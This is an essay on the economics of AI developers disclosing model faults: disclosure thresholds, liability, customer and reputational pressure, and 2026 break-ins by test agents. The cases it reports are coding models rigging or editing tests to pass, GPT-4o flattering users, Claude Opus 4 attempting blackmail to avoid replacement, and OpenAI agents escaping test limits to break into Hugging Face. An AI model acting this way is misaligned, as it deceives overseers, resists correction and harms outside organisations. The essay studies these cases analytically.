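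In an example with eight developers, four have tested their models and found one at each quality level. The other four have not run the test, and their models are worth $25 on average. If the two tested developers with the worst models, worth $10 and $20, stay silent, the six silent developers' models are worth about $21.70 on average. Both bad developers then get more than their models are worth, because customers can't tell them apart from developers that never tested. If fewer than a third of developers had skipped the test, the $20 developer would report its result, but the $10 developer would stay silent as long as any developer might not have tested.

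Smith suggests using the cost explanation where managers obviously have the information, and Dye's where outsiders cannot tell whether they have it, as with the results of drug trials. Customers can assume the developer of a released model has tested for well-known dangers, so if it says nothing about them, disclosure is probably expensive. Dye's explanation fits internal use better, since regulators often cannot tell which internal models exist.

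This suggests a fairly easy remedy. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to learn whether it has received information. If an outside evaluator published a list of the tests a developer had run, even without the results, customers could distinguish a developer that was withholding bad results from one that had no results.

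### A threshold for a single fault

A simpler calculation will do for a single fault. Let *C* be the cost of reporting it, including lost sales, delayed releases and lawyers' fees. If the developer keeps quiet and someone finds out, it pays *C* anyway and a further amount *L* for the lawsuits, lost trust and extra damage that its silence caused. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing. With a chance *p* of discovery, silence costs *p*(*C* + *L*) on average. A developer that counts only money therefore reports the fault if

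*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose reporting costs $100 million and concealment would add $300 million. The threshold is then 100/400, or 25%. The table shows how it changes with a fine for concealment and the cost of reporting. The figures are illustrative.

| Cost of reporting | Extra cost if someone finds out | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $300 million | 25% |
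| $100 million | $300 million plus a $1 million fine | 24.9% |
| $100 million | $300 million plus a fine of 3% of a $50 billion turnover | 5.3% |
| $400 million | $300 million | 57% |
| $400 million | $300 million plus the same 3% fine | 18% |

The $1 million fine, which is on the scale of those in American state laws, makes almost no difference to a company that already risks $300 million. The 3% fine, which is on the scale of the EU's, comes to $1.5 billion and makes a large difference if the developer believes it would have to pay. If it thinks a regulator would have only a 50% chance of proving that it knew about the fault, the threshold rises from 5.3% to 8.7%.

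The last two rows describe a fault that is more embarrassing to admit. Reporting a serious fault tends to harm the developer more, since customers may leave or a government may block the model. Unless the harm from hiding a fault rises by as much, a developer has the most reason to hide its worst faults.

The chance of discovery should cover the whole period in which discovery would still hurt the developer. A 3% chance each month may look negligible to a manager, but it comes to 31% over a year, which is above the 25% threshold.

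A developer can also put off the decision. Suppose that reporting today costs $100 million, but reporting next month, with a fix ready, would cost $60 million. Waiting saves $40 million if nobody discovers the fault first and costs an extra $300 million if somebody does. Reporting today is cheaper only if the chance of discovery during that month is above about 12%. Few faults are that likely to be discovered in a given month, so a developer may intend to report a fault and still report it late. With the 3% fine, that threshold falls to about 2%. A legal deadline has a similar effect because it makes the wait itself punishable.

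The cost of reporting also depends on who receives the report. Suppose a confidential report to a regulator costs $20 million in staff time and follow-up questions. If the public later learned of the fault, the developer would still lose the $100 million but avoid the $300 million for concealment. Reporting then pays if the chance of discovery is above 20/300, or about 7%. A confidential channel can encourage reporting almost as much as the very large fine, but it helps customers only if the regulator acts on the report.

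### Where the rule can mislead

Companies sometimes disclose more bad news than this kind of calculation predicts. Smith cites research on managers' earnings forecasts which found that standard models cannot explain how often managers publish bad forecasts. He suggests that managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for openness, among other reasons. Both motives belong in *L*, so an estimate that omits them will make a developer look more secretive than it is. Some managers also report faults because they think they should, which the rule does not include.

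The people deciding whether to report a fault may also misjudge the chance that others will discover it. A team that has just found a fault knows how hard it was to find and may assume that nobody else will find it. A prediction of what a developer will do should therefore use the developer's own estimate of that chance, which may be well below the real one.

Larger penalties can lead to less disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages if an investigator later discovers that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The damages are a multiple of the buyer's overpayment. Under a wide range of assumptions, raising the multiple makes the seller disclose less often. Buyers expect compensation if they have been misled, so they pay more when a seller is silent, which makes silence more attractive.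 In the published version, Dye (2017) finds that a higher chance of catching the seller can have the same effect.

The fines in the table avoid this problem because the state collects them, so they do not make a silent developer's product more attractive to customers. Compensation paid to customers could, because a business that expected its supplier to cover any loss from a hidden fault would worry less about buying from a developer that published nothing.

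### The decision not to look

A developer can also avoid having to report a fault by never finding it. The eight developers show how a reporting duty might encourage this. Without a duty, a developer that doesn't test gets about $21.70. One that tests can publish a good result or hide a bad one, so it gets $40, $30, $21.70 or $21.70, depending on which of the four equally likely quality levels it finds. The average is about $28.30, so the test is worth up to $6.70 to the developer.

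Now suppose the law makes every developer publish what it knows. Buyers then know that a developer that publishes nothing hasn't tested its model, so an untested model sells for $25. A tested one sells for $40, $30, $20 or $10, which also averages $25. The developer gains nothing by testing and will skip any test that costs money. The law has removed the profit from hiding bad results, which had paid for the tests.

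Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model this more fully. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. Under a disclosure duty, the firm still gains from knowing this, because it can set a better price. With a straight-line demand curve, its gain is exactly half the information's value to society. But firms always have less reason to investigate under a duty than without one. They show that either rule can be better overall, because a duty gives customers everything firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to investigate and publish good news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

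In this model, information about a product's risk helps customers decide whether to buy it, but the firm cannot use that information to make the product safer. A developer that finds a fault in an AI system can often repair it, which helps even people who never hear about the fault. Discouraging tests would therefore do more damage than the model implies. But a developer also has reasons to test that the model leaves out, since a fault may make its product worse or harm the company itself.

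Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that sellers have too much incentive to investigate when they may keep quiet, and that a duty to disclose benefits society when it applies to sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies such results, concluding that a duty works ideally if buyer and seller start out equally well informed, but not if the seller knows more even before investigating. The second case is closer to a developer's, since its engineers may suspect a weakness long before anyone formally tests for it.

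One remedy is to require developers to test for faults as well as report them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they point out that real testing rules are narrow. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Rules for frontier models are harder to write, because nobody has thought to test for some of the most important faults.

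A reporting duty also requires a way to establish what the developer knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, because it can demand documents and make people testify under oath. A developer that expects this might stop writing down its suspicions. Protecting employees who come forward makes avoiding written records less useful, since those employees can still describe what they saw.

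### How liability pushes both ways

Legal liability can encourage a developer to report or to keep quiet, depending on what triggers it. Suppose injured customers learn whom to sue when a developer admits a fault, and their claims come to $200 million. Reporting would then cost $300 million, and the threshold would rise from 25% to 50%. If courts instead imposed an extra $200 million only when a developer had concealed a fault, the threshold would fall to about 17%.

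Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it was less careful than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms meet this standard and so expect to pay nothing, which gives them the same incentives to investigate and disclose as they would have without liability. But nobody yet agrees on what counts as adequate care for a frontier model, so a developer could not be sure it had met the standard.

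Strict liability makes the firm pay for harm no matter how careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk, so in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, making disclosure mandatory has no effect. The firm still wants to know the risk because it will bear the cost and can set its price accordingly.

The result changes if users can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. A firm that has to pay for the harm then wants to disclose even very bad news, because careful users are harmed less and it pays less compensation. A business that knew an AI agent sometimes deleted files could keep backups or restrict the agent's access, which would save a strictly liable developer money. Polinsky and Shavell add that users need a reason to take precautions, so the firm should not have to compensate those who were careless.

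This works best for harm to customers the developer can warn. Bystanders may be unable to protect themselves, and liability is a weaker incentive when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

A developer could also accept liability voluntarily. Grossman shows that when buyers cannot verify quality directly, a seller can offer a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers who are offered less than a full warranty then suspect that the product is bad. Customers might similarly learn more from a promise to pay for damage caused by an agent than from the developer's own description of its safeguards.

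### Fixing a fault without reporting it

A developer can repair a fault without ever disclosing it. This is often the cheapest option, because outsiders are less likely to discover a fault that has been repaired. Suppose a fix costs $20 million and reduces the chance of discovery from 40% to 10%. The average costs below use the earlier figures for reporting and concealment.

| Course of action | Without a fine | With a fine of 3% of turnover |
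|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet and do nothing | $160 million | $760 million |
| Fix it quietly | $60 million | $210 million |
| Fix it and report it | $120 million | $120 million |

Without a fine, the developer saves $60 million by fixing the fault quietly instead of reporting it. If it could not fix the fault quietly, it would report it, because the 40% chance of discovery is above the 25% threshold at which reporting costs less. A quiet fix lowers that chance to 10%, which is below the threshold. The large fine lowers the threshold to 5.3%, so reporting costs least even when a quiet fix is possible.

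The developer of a hosted model can often change the model or its safeguards on its own computers without users noticing. The developer of an open-weight model has to persuade users to replace their copies, which is hard to do without telling them why. A quiet fix is also easier during internal use, when only employees might notice the change.

Fixing a fault without reporting it helps, and may be enough if the fault is minor. But if an agent has broken into another company's systems, that company needs to know so it can check what the agent copied or changed. Other developers may have the same fault and not know it. Outsiders also cannot test whether the repair works if they do not know about the problem.

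A developer can report a fault without fixing it. If removing an unwanted behaviour would require expensive retraining, the developer may prefer to describe the behaviour in the model's documentation and keep selling the model. A reporting rule does not by itself require a repair, though publicity may make one more urgent.

### Evidence from software security

Software companies face a similar choice when someone tells them about a security hole in their product. They can release a patch, a small update that closes the hole, or leave it for later and hope attackers don't find it. Disclosing the hole publicly puts pressure on the company to fix it but also helps attackers find it.

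*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) measured how disclosure affected the speed at which companies patched security holes. It used records from SecurityFocus, a website about security holes, and CERT/CC, which coordinates between the people who find holes and the companies that have to fix them. Disclosure made a company 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also patched severe holes faster, and open-source developers were quicker than those that kept their code secret.

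These figures come from a conference paper, which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) developed into a journal article, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. The data are observational, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of holes that people chose to publish. But the result fits the threshold rule, because once a hole is public, the company no longer gains anything by keeping quiet, and each further day without a patch exposes its customers.

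Immediate disclosure can speed up a patch without making customers safer. Suppose a company would take 60 days to patch a secret hole and 31 days to patch a public one. Disclosure would leave customers exposed for 29 fewer days, but every attacker would know about the hole for the remaining 31. Whether disclosure is better depends on how many attackers would have found the hole themselves. A disclosure deadline is a compromise, since the company has time to prepare a patch and knows when the secrecy will end.

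Companies also responded more slowly to holes that CERT/CC did not handle. Arora and colleagues suggest that the centre may have had better lines of communication with the companies and that they found its analysis useful. If so, a body that receives reports about AI faults would need both the power to publish and staff who understand the faults.

The evidence applies best to faults in the software around a model, such as a hole in the system that monitors an agent. Engineers usually know how to close such a hole once they find it. But they may have no reliable way to remove a model's tendency to deceive, so a deadline for fixing it could lead them to make a superficial repair that hides the behaviour from the tests.

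### Questions to ask about a fault

To estimate whether a developer will report a particular fault early, an outsider can ask these questions:

1. Does the developer know about the fault, and could anyone prove that it does? If it has not run the relevant test, what would a bad result oblige it to do?
2. Who else could discover the fault, and how soon? Users can stumble on a fault in a released model, and a company that an agent has attacked may have its own records. For internal use there may be only employees.
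3. Who would receive the report, and what would it cost the developer in lost sales, delays and claims for damages?
4. What would concealment add to that cost? A fine counts only in proportion to the chance that the developer would actually have to pay it.
5. Could the developer fix the fault quietly? If so, how likely is discovery after the fix?
6. What would the developer save by waiting another month?
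7. Would a report mainly help people protect themselves, or would it help attackers first?

If users find a way around the safeguards of a popular hosted model and share it online, the developer cannot keep the problem secret for long. It will probably acknowledge the problem soon, perhaps after a short wait for a fix. An outsider can predict this fairly confidently without knowing much about the company's finances.

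A harder case is a model that sometimes falsifies its test results and is used only inside the company. If the chance that outsiders discover the fault is 2%, a developer that considers only money will not report it, even with a fine of 3% of turnover. With the earlier figures, the fine would have to reach $4.6 billion, or about 9% of turnover, before reporting became the cheaper choice. The 3% fine would be enough if an inspector or a protected whistleblower raised the chance of discovery to 6%.

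## What customers and reputation reward, and what they miss

A developer may fix a fault without being fined or inspected if its customers would otherwise leave. But customers will leave only if they notice the fault and dislike it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Customers dislike it | Customers like it or do not mind |
|---|---|---|
| They can see it | A coding model cheats on tests | A chatbot flatters its users |
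| They cannot see it | An agent breaks into another company's systems during internal use | A model that is good at biology could help someone else plan an attack |

### Cheating that programmers noticed

Programmers check code by running tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes cheated on these tests. After failing several times to solve a problem properly, it might write code that returned the answer a test expected, or change the test itself. Anthropic had noticed this before the release and described it in the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. Programmers also complained, because code that only satisfies the tests will fail when people use it.

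Three months later, Anthropic released its Claude 4 models and reported that, by its own measurement, they were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks particularly prone to them. The complaints probably helped, but Anthropic already knew about the fault and had its own reasons to fix it, since its engineers also program with Claude.

The cheating became less common but did not stop. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic describes a task in which Claude Opus 4 had to improve how a program handled invalid version numbers. One test mistakenly required the program to reject a valid number. After trying several other approaches, the model added code that detected when this test was running and produced the required error. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of a set of impossible coding problems and Mythos Preview on 37.5%, according to *Reward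 Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview.

A customer who only checked whether the tests passed would have been satisfied with Opus 4's work on the version numbers. Programmers discover this kind of cheating when they read the code or when the program later breaks. As models write more code than anyone has time to read, customers will notice less of the cheating, and their complaints will become a weaker check.

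### Flattery that users liked at first

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

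The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying a new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have confirmed their suspicion. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

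The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' comments and its own monitoring that something was wrong. The model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

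The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had just been trained to increase. Users also rate an answer when they read it. If flattery encourages someone to leave a job or stop a treatment, the harm comes later, and they may never connect it with the chatbot.

OpenAI reacted quickly once a large public could see that its GPT‑4o update was too flattering. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that statement as "relatively thin" but welcomed the much fuller account that followed within days (Willison 2025). Public criticism may have improved the disclosure as well as the model. But a slightly less flattering update might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

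OpenAI promised to let concerns about hallucination, deception and personality block a release, even when users liked the model. Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. By making the promise, OpenAI in effect admitted that customer approval is a poor test for some faults.

### Faults that customers never meet

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes break-ins in 2026 by OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal agents. Ordinary customers had no way to notice them. Customers might well dislike such behaviour, but they can react only after someone tells them. Even then, many will stay if the product works as well as before.

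Outside testing does not fill this gap, because it often comes too late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use. OpenAI indicated that these tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Customers have even less reason to object to a dangerous ability that is useful to them. Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people plan to obtain a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable if Claude multiplied scores by no more than 2.8. It considered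 the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger protections.

A biology student benefits from the same knowledge and doesn't see the danger. If the protections sometimes block a harmless question, the student may even prefer a competitor's model. The trial was presumably expensive, and no customer would have noticed if Anthropic had skipped it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded nine companies in 2026 and found that none had run trials of this kind on the flagship models the reviewers assessed.

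### What different customers ask for

Business clients have the most influence over a developer like Anthropic, which gets about three quarters of its revenue from large customers. They need reliable models, protection for their data and documents for their auditors. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that business clients reward openness, but none of the three is a leading frontier developer, so they may have less to hide from rivals.

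Customers also disagree about speed. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Other users noticed that the work had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a post by a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering. Fortune (2026) described a revolt by some of Anthropic's most prolific users. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April and later published an explanation that included two other causes. Customers can evidently force a company to correct and explain a fault when it spoils their own work.

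Consumers tend to want quick, pleasant answers and few refusals. They notice when a model refuses a harmless request, but when it complies with a dangerous one, usually the only customer who sees it is the person who wanted the help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won praise for refusing fewer harmless requests, which was a real improvement. But developers cannot always tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, so pressure to refuse less can also weaken necessary refusals.

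Cloud partners, such as Amazon and Google, sell access to other companies' models through their data centres. They earn more when customers use the models more, so they want frequent releases and plenty of capacity. They also want to avoid scandals and the sudden withdrawal of models, because their clients build products on them. A large partner could demand more information from a developer than an ordinary customer gets. But it would probably use that power mostly to protect its service, and it may also compete with the developer or own a stake in it.

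Government clients may want a model to do things the public version refuses, such as military planning. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Secrecy makes faults in this work harder for outsiders to find, and a military client may not want to disclose a failure.

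### Scoring companies on their promises

Reputation could discourage some of the faults that customers miss, if somebody investigates and publishes the results. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept them.

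Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, about 76%, and the whole team settled the others. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13.3%.

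All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Far fewer provided evidence of work that customers don't see. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. If someone stole the weights, customers would notice no difference in the service. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% is possible, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three requirements, so the average can't be higher than 21%.

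A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because companies had promised to publish only some of this information. They also have good reasons to keep security details secret. Some points were easy to earn, though. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether they changed any company's behaviour.

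### Two broader scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers openness more generally, from the data used in training to a model's effects on the economy. Two of its researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, which borrowed from the index's method. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

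Some of the fall came from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several existing ones. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the top scorers.

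Five of the largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, reputation may prevent the worst secrecy but do little to reward further openness.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to assess safety more directly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public information up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares the results with those from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

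| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | |

Anthropic came first with only a C+. The companies did worst on preparing for AI that could escape human control, where the best grade was a D+. Small changes in the scores mean little, since the indicators changed between editions and the experts could weigh them as they liked.

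Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Their views may make the grades harsher overall without necessarily changing the ranking. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose business users can add the safety controls they need. That is true of careful users, but careless or malicious users can leave the controls out.

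The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has trouble telling a secretive company from an unsafe one. Testing the models directly avoids part of this problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests can show buyers something they would not discover on their own, but they cover only released models.

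### Whether low scores change conduct

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the number of replies as a sign that they care. But xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026, and its score fell by almost half in a year. A company that does not mind a bad grade can stop cooperating.

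The best evidence that scoring can work comes from the 2024 transparency index, which asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. A year later, the scores had lost much of that gain. Reputational pressure may therefore need constant effort from scorers, and companies can withdraw information when their priorities change.

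Public pressure may also have affected whistleblowing policies, which tell employees how to raise concerns and how they are protected. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began a campaign to get AI companies to publish these policies. At the time, only OpenAI had published its policy, after revelations about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. Anthropic said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it planned to share more, and it later published its policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes the campaign's founder, Karl Koch, welcoming the plan because neither regulators nor a scandal had forced it.

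Anthropic may have been willing to publish its policy anyway, so the campaign and the survey may not be the only reasons it did. Four of the six major companies still had no public policy when the AI Whistleblower Initiative responded to Anthropic's. One company, which The Information does not name, had sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

Publishing a policy is easy, but the companies retreated from a promise that would be much harder to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-scoring companies in the index, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. Several companies did publish fuller safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks, but they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so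 the law may explain that improvement better than the grades do.

The scores thus give little reason to expect a company to accept a costly delay for the sake of its reputation. They can help indirectly by showing journalists, clients and legislators which questions to ask.

### The price of a good name

A reputation for safety can help an AI developer win customers. A bank that buys an AI model has to answer to its own customers and regulators, but it can't examine how the developer trains the model or uses it internally. Choosing a supplier known for caution is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Such a reputation takes years to build, and a developer could lose it quickly by hiding a serious fault, so it has a reason to be honest.

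Anthropic's success fits this argument, but customers also buy its models for their programming ability, so the company's growth does not show how much its reputation for safety is worth.

The same reputation makes admitting a fault more damaging. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The Stack noted that this attracted more headlines than other findings, although the behaviour emerged only after deliberate prompting. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude 4 You* that OpenAI's o3 model would do the same with far less provocation. Anthropic got the bad publicity because it had looked for the behaviour and published what it found.

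Mowshowitz quotes David Manheim's comparison with car companies. If only one company published how many people its cars killed or injured, it would look terribly unsafe, yet it would have the clearest incentive to reduce the number. Readers would need the other companies' figures to judge it fairly.

A reputation for safety can also draw more press attention to bad news. In July 2026 Anthropic again led the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasted that ranking with a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei had conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. The same answer from a less admired company might have attracted less attention.

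A good reputation therefore increases both the damage a company suffers from reporting a fault and the extra damage from hiding it. It lowers the disclosure threshold only if the extra damage from hiding rises proportionally more. That is likely when users or victims will probably discover the fault and would feel betrayed if the company had known about it. If only a few employees have seen an embarrassing test result, the company may worry more about bad headlines than about being caught hiding it. Its managers would have less to fear from the headlines if competitors also had to run the same test and publish their results.

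## Checking the estimate against the incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from several AI developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests and training. Most apparently did not notice, so the developers had to decide whether to report faults that outsiders might never have discovered. The dates of those decisions allow a rough check of the threshold rule.

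Three delays matter in each case: from the event to its detection, from detection to telling the affected organisation, and from detection to telling the public. The first depends on how closely the developer watches its models, and the other two depend on how it acts on what it knows. The threshold rule predicts when a developer will tell others, but not how soon it will notice the event.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

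The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case because OpenAI published a technical report about it on 26 August. The table lists the main events and decisions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team notices such access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
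| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a software service, and take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the software, about the security hole |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
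| 19 July | After a third alert, OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after the alert of 19 July and told the public a day later. That public disclosure came 24 days after the alert of 27 June and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

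On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents in a test were moving through OpenAI's network in a way nobody had intended. That was a fault in itself, although there was not yet a break-in at Hugging Face to report. A short pause at that point might not have prevented the break-in. After the second alert, OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing within two days, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

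Different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened. One team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and the on-call staff had seen agents exchanging messages in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why those messages mattered. OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July also suggests that it did not yet know its own agents were the intruders, since a company hiding its part in a break-in would have had little reason to draw the victim's attention.

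OpenAI's quick disclosure after 19 July is weak evidence of how open it is. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI had almost no chance of keeping its role secret, and the threshold rule predicts that a developer in that position will disclose its role at once.

The report to JFrog is better evidence for the rule, because OpenAI was under no such pressure. It told JFrog about the security hole within a day of finding out that agents had taken over the service. Software companies routinely report such holes to each other in confidence. Reporting this one did OpenAI very little harm and helped it get the hole fixed. The public heard nothing about the agents for another two weeks.

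### A quick announcement and a slow account

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The announcement did not mention the sighting in May or the alert in June. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

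OpenAI described both earlier warnings in the technical report, 36 days after its first announcement. An investigation of this size takes time, and the people who wrote the announcement may not have known about the events of May and June. Still, for five weeks the company appeared to have responded promptly, while the facts that reflected worst on its decisions remained unpublished. OpenAI then published those facts itself and conceded that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

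By then, staying silent had become riskier for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the same week and that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. An AI safety group later sued the company over the break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). A court or an attorney general may eventually obtain the messages OpenAI's staff exchanged in May and June, which would be much better evidence of what the staff understood than the company's own account.

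### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives their concerns about how the company monitored its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, according to its report, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

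OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for concerns and acts immediately when outside researchers report a security hole. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that he said OpenAI had slowed some of its development and needed to improve faster. Some outside researchers dispute that the company acts immediately. They had found holes that let them read employees' internal messages, and they say OpenAI initially disregarded their findings.

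AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. These complaints mainly concerned how easily outsiders could obtain OpenAI's secrets, so they are weaker evidence about its supervision of agents. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security. One source said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

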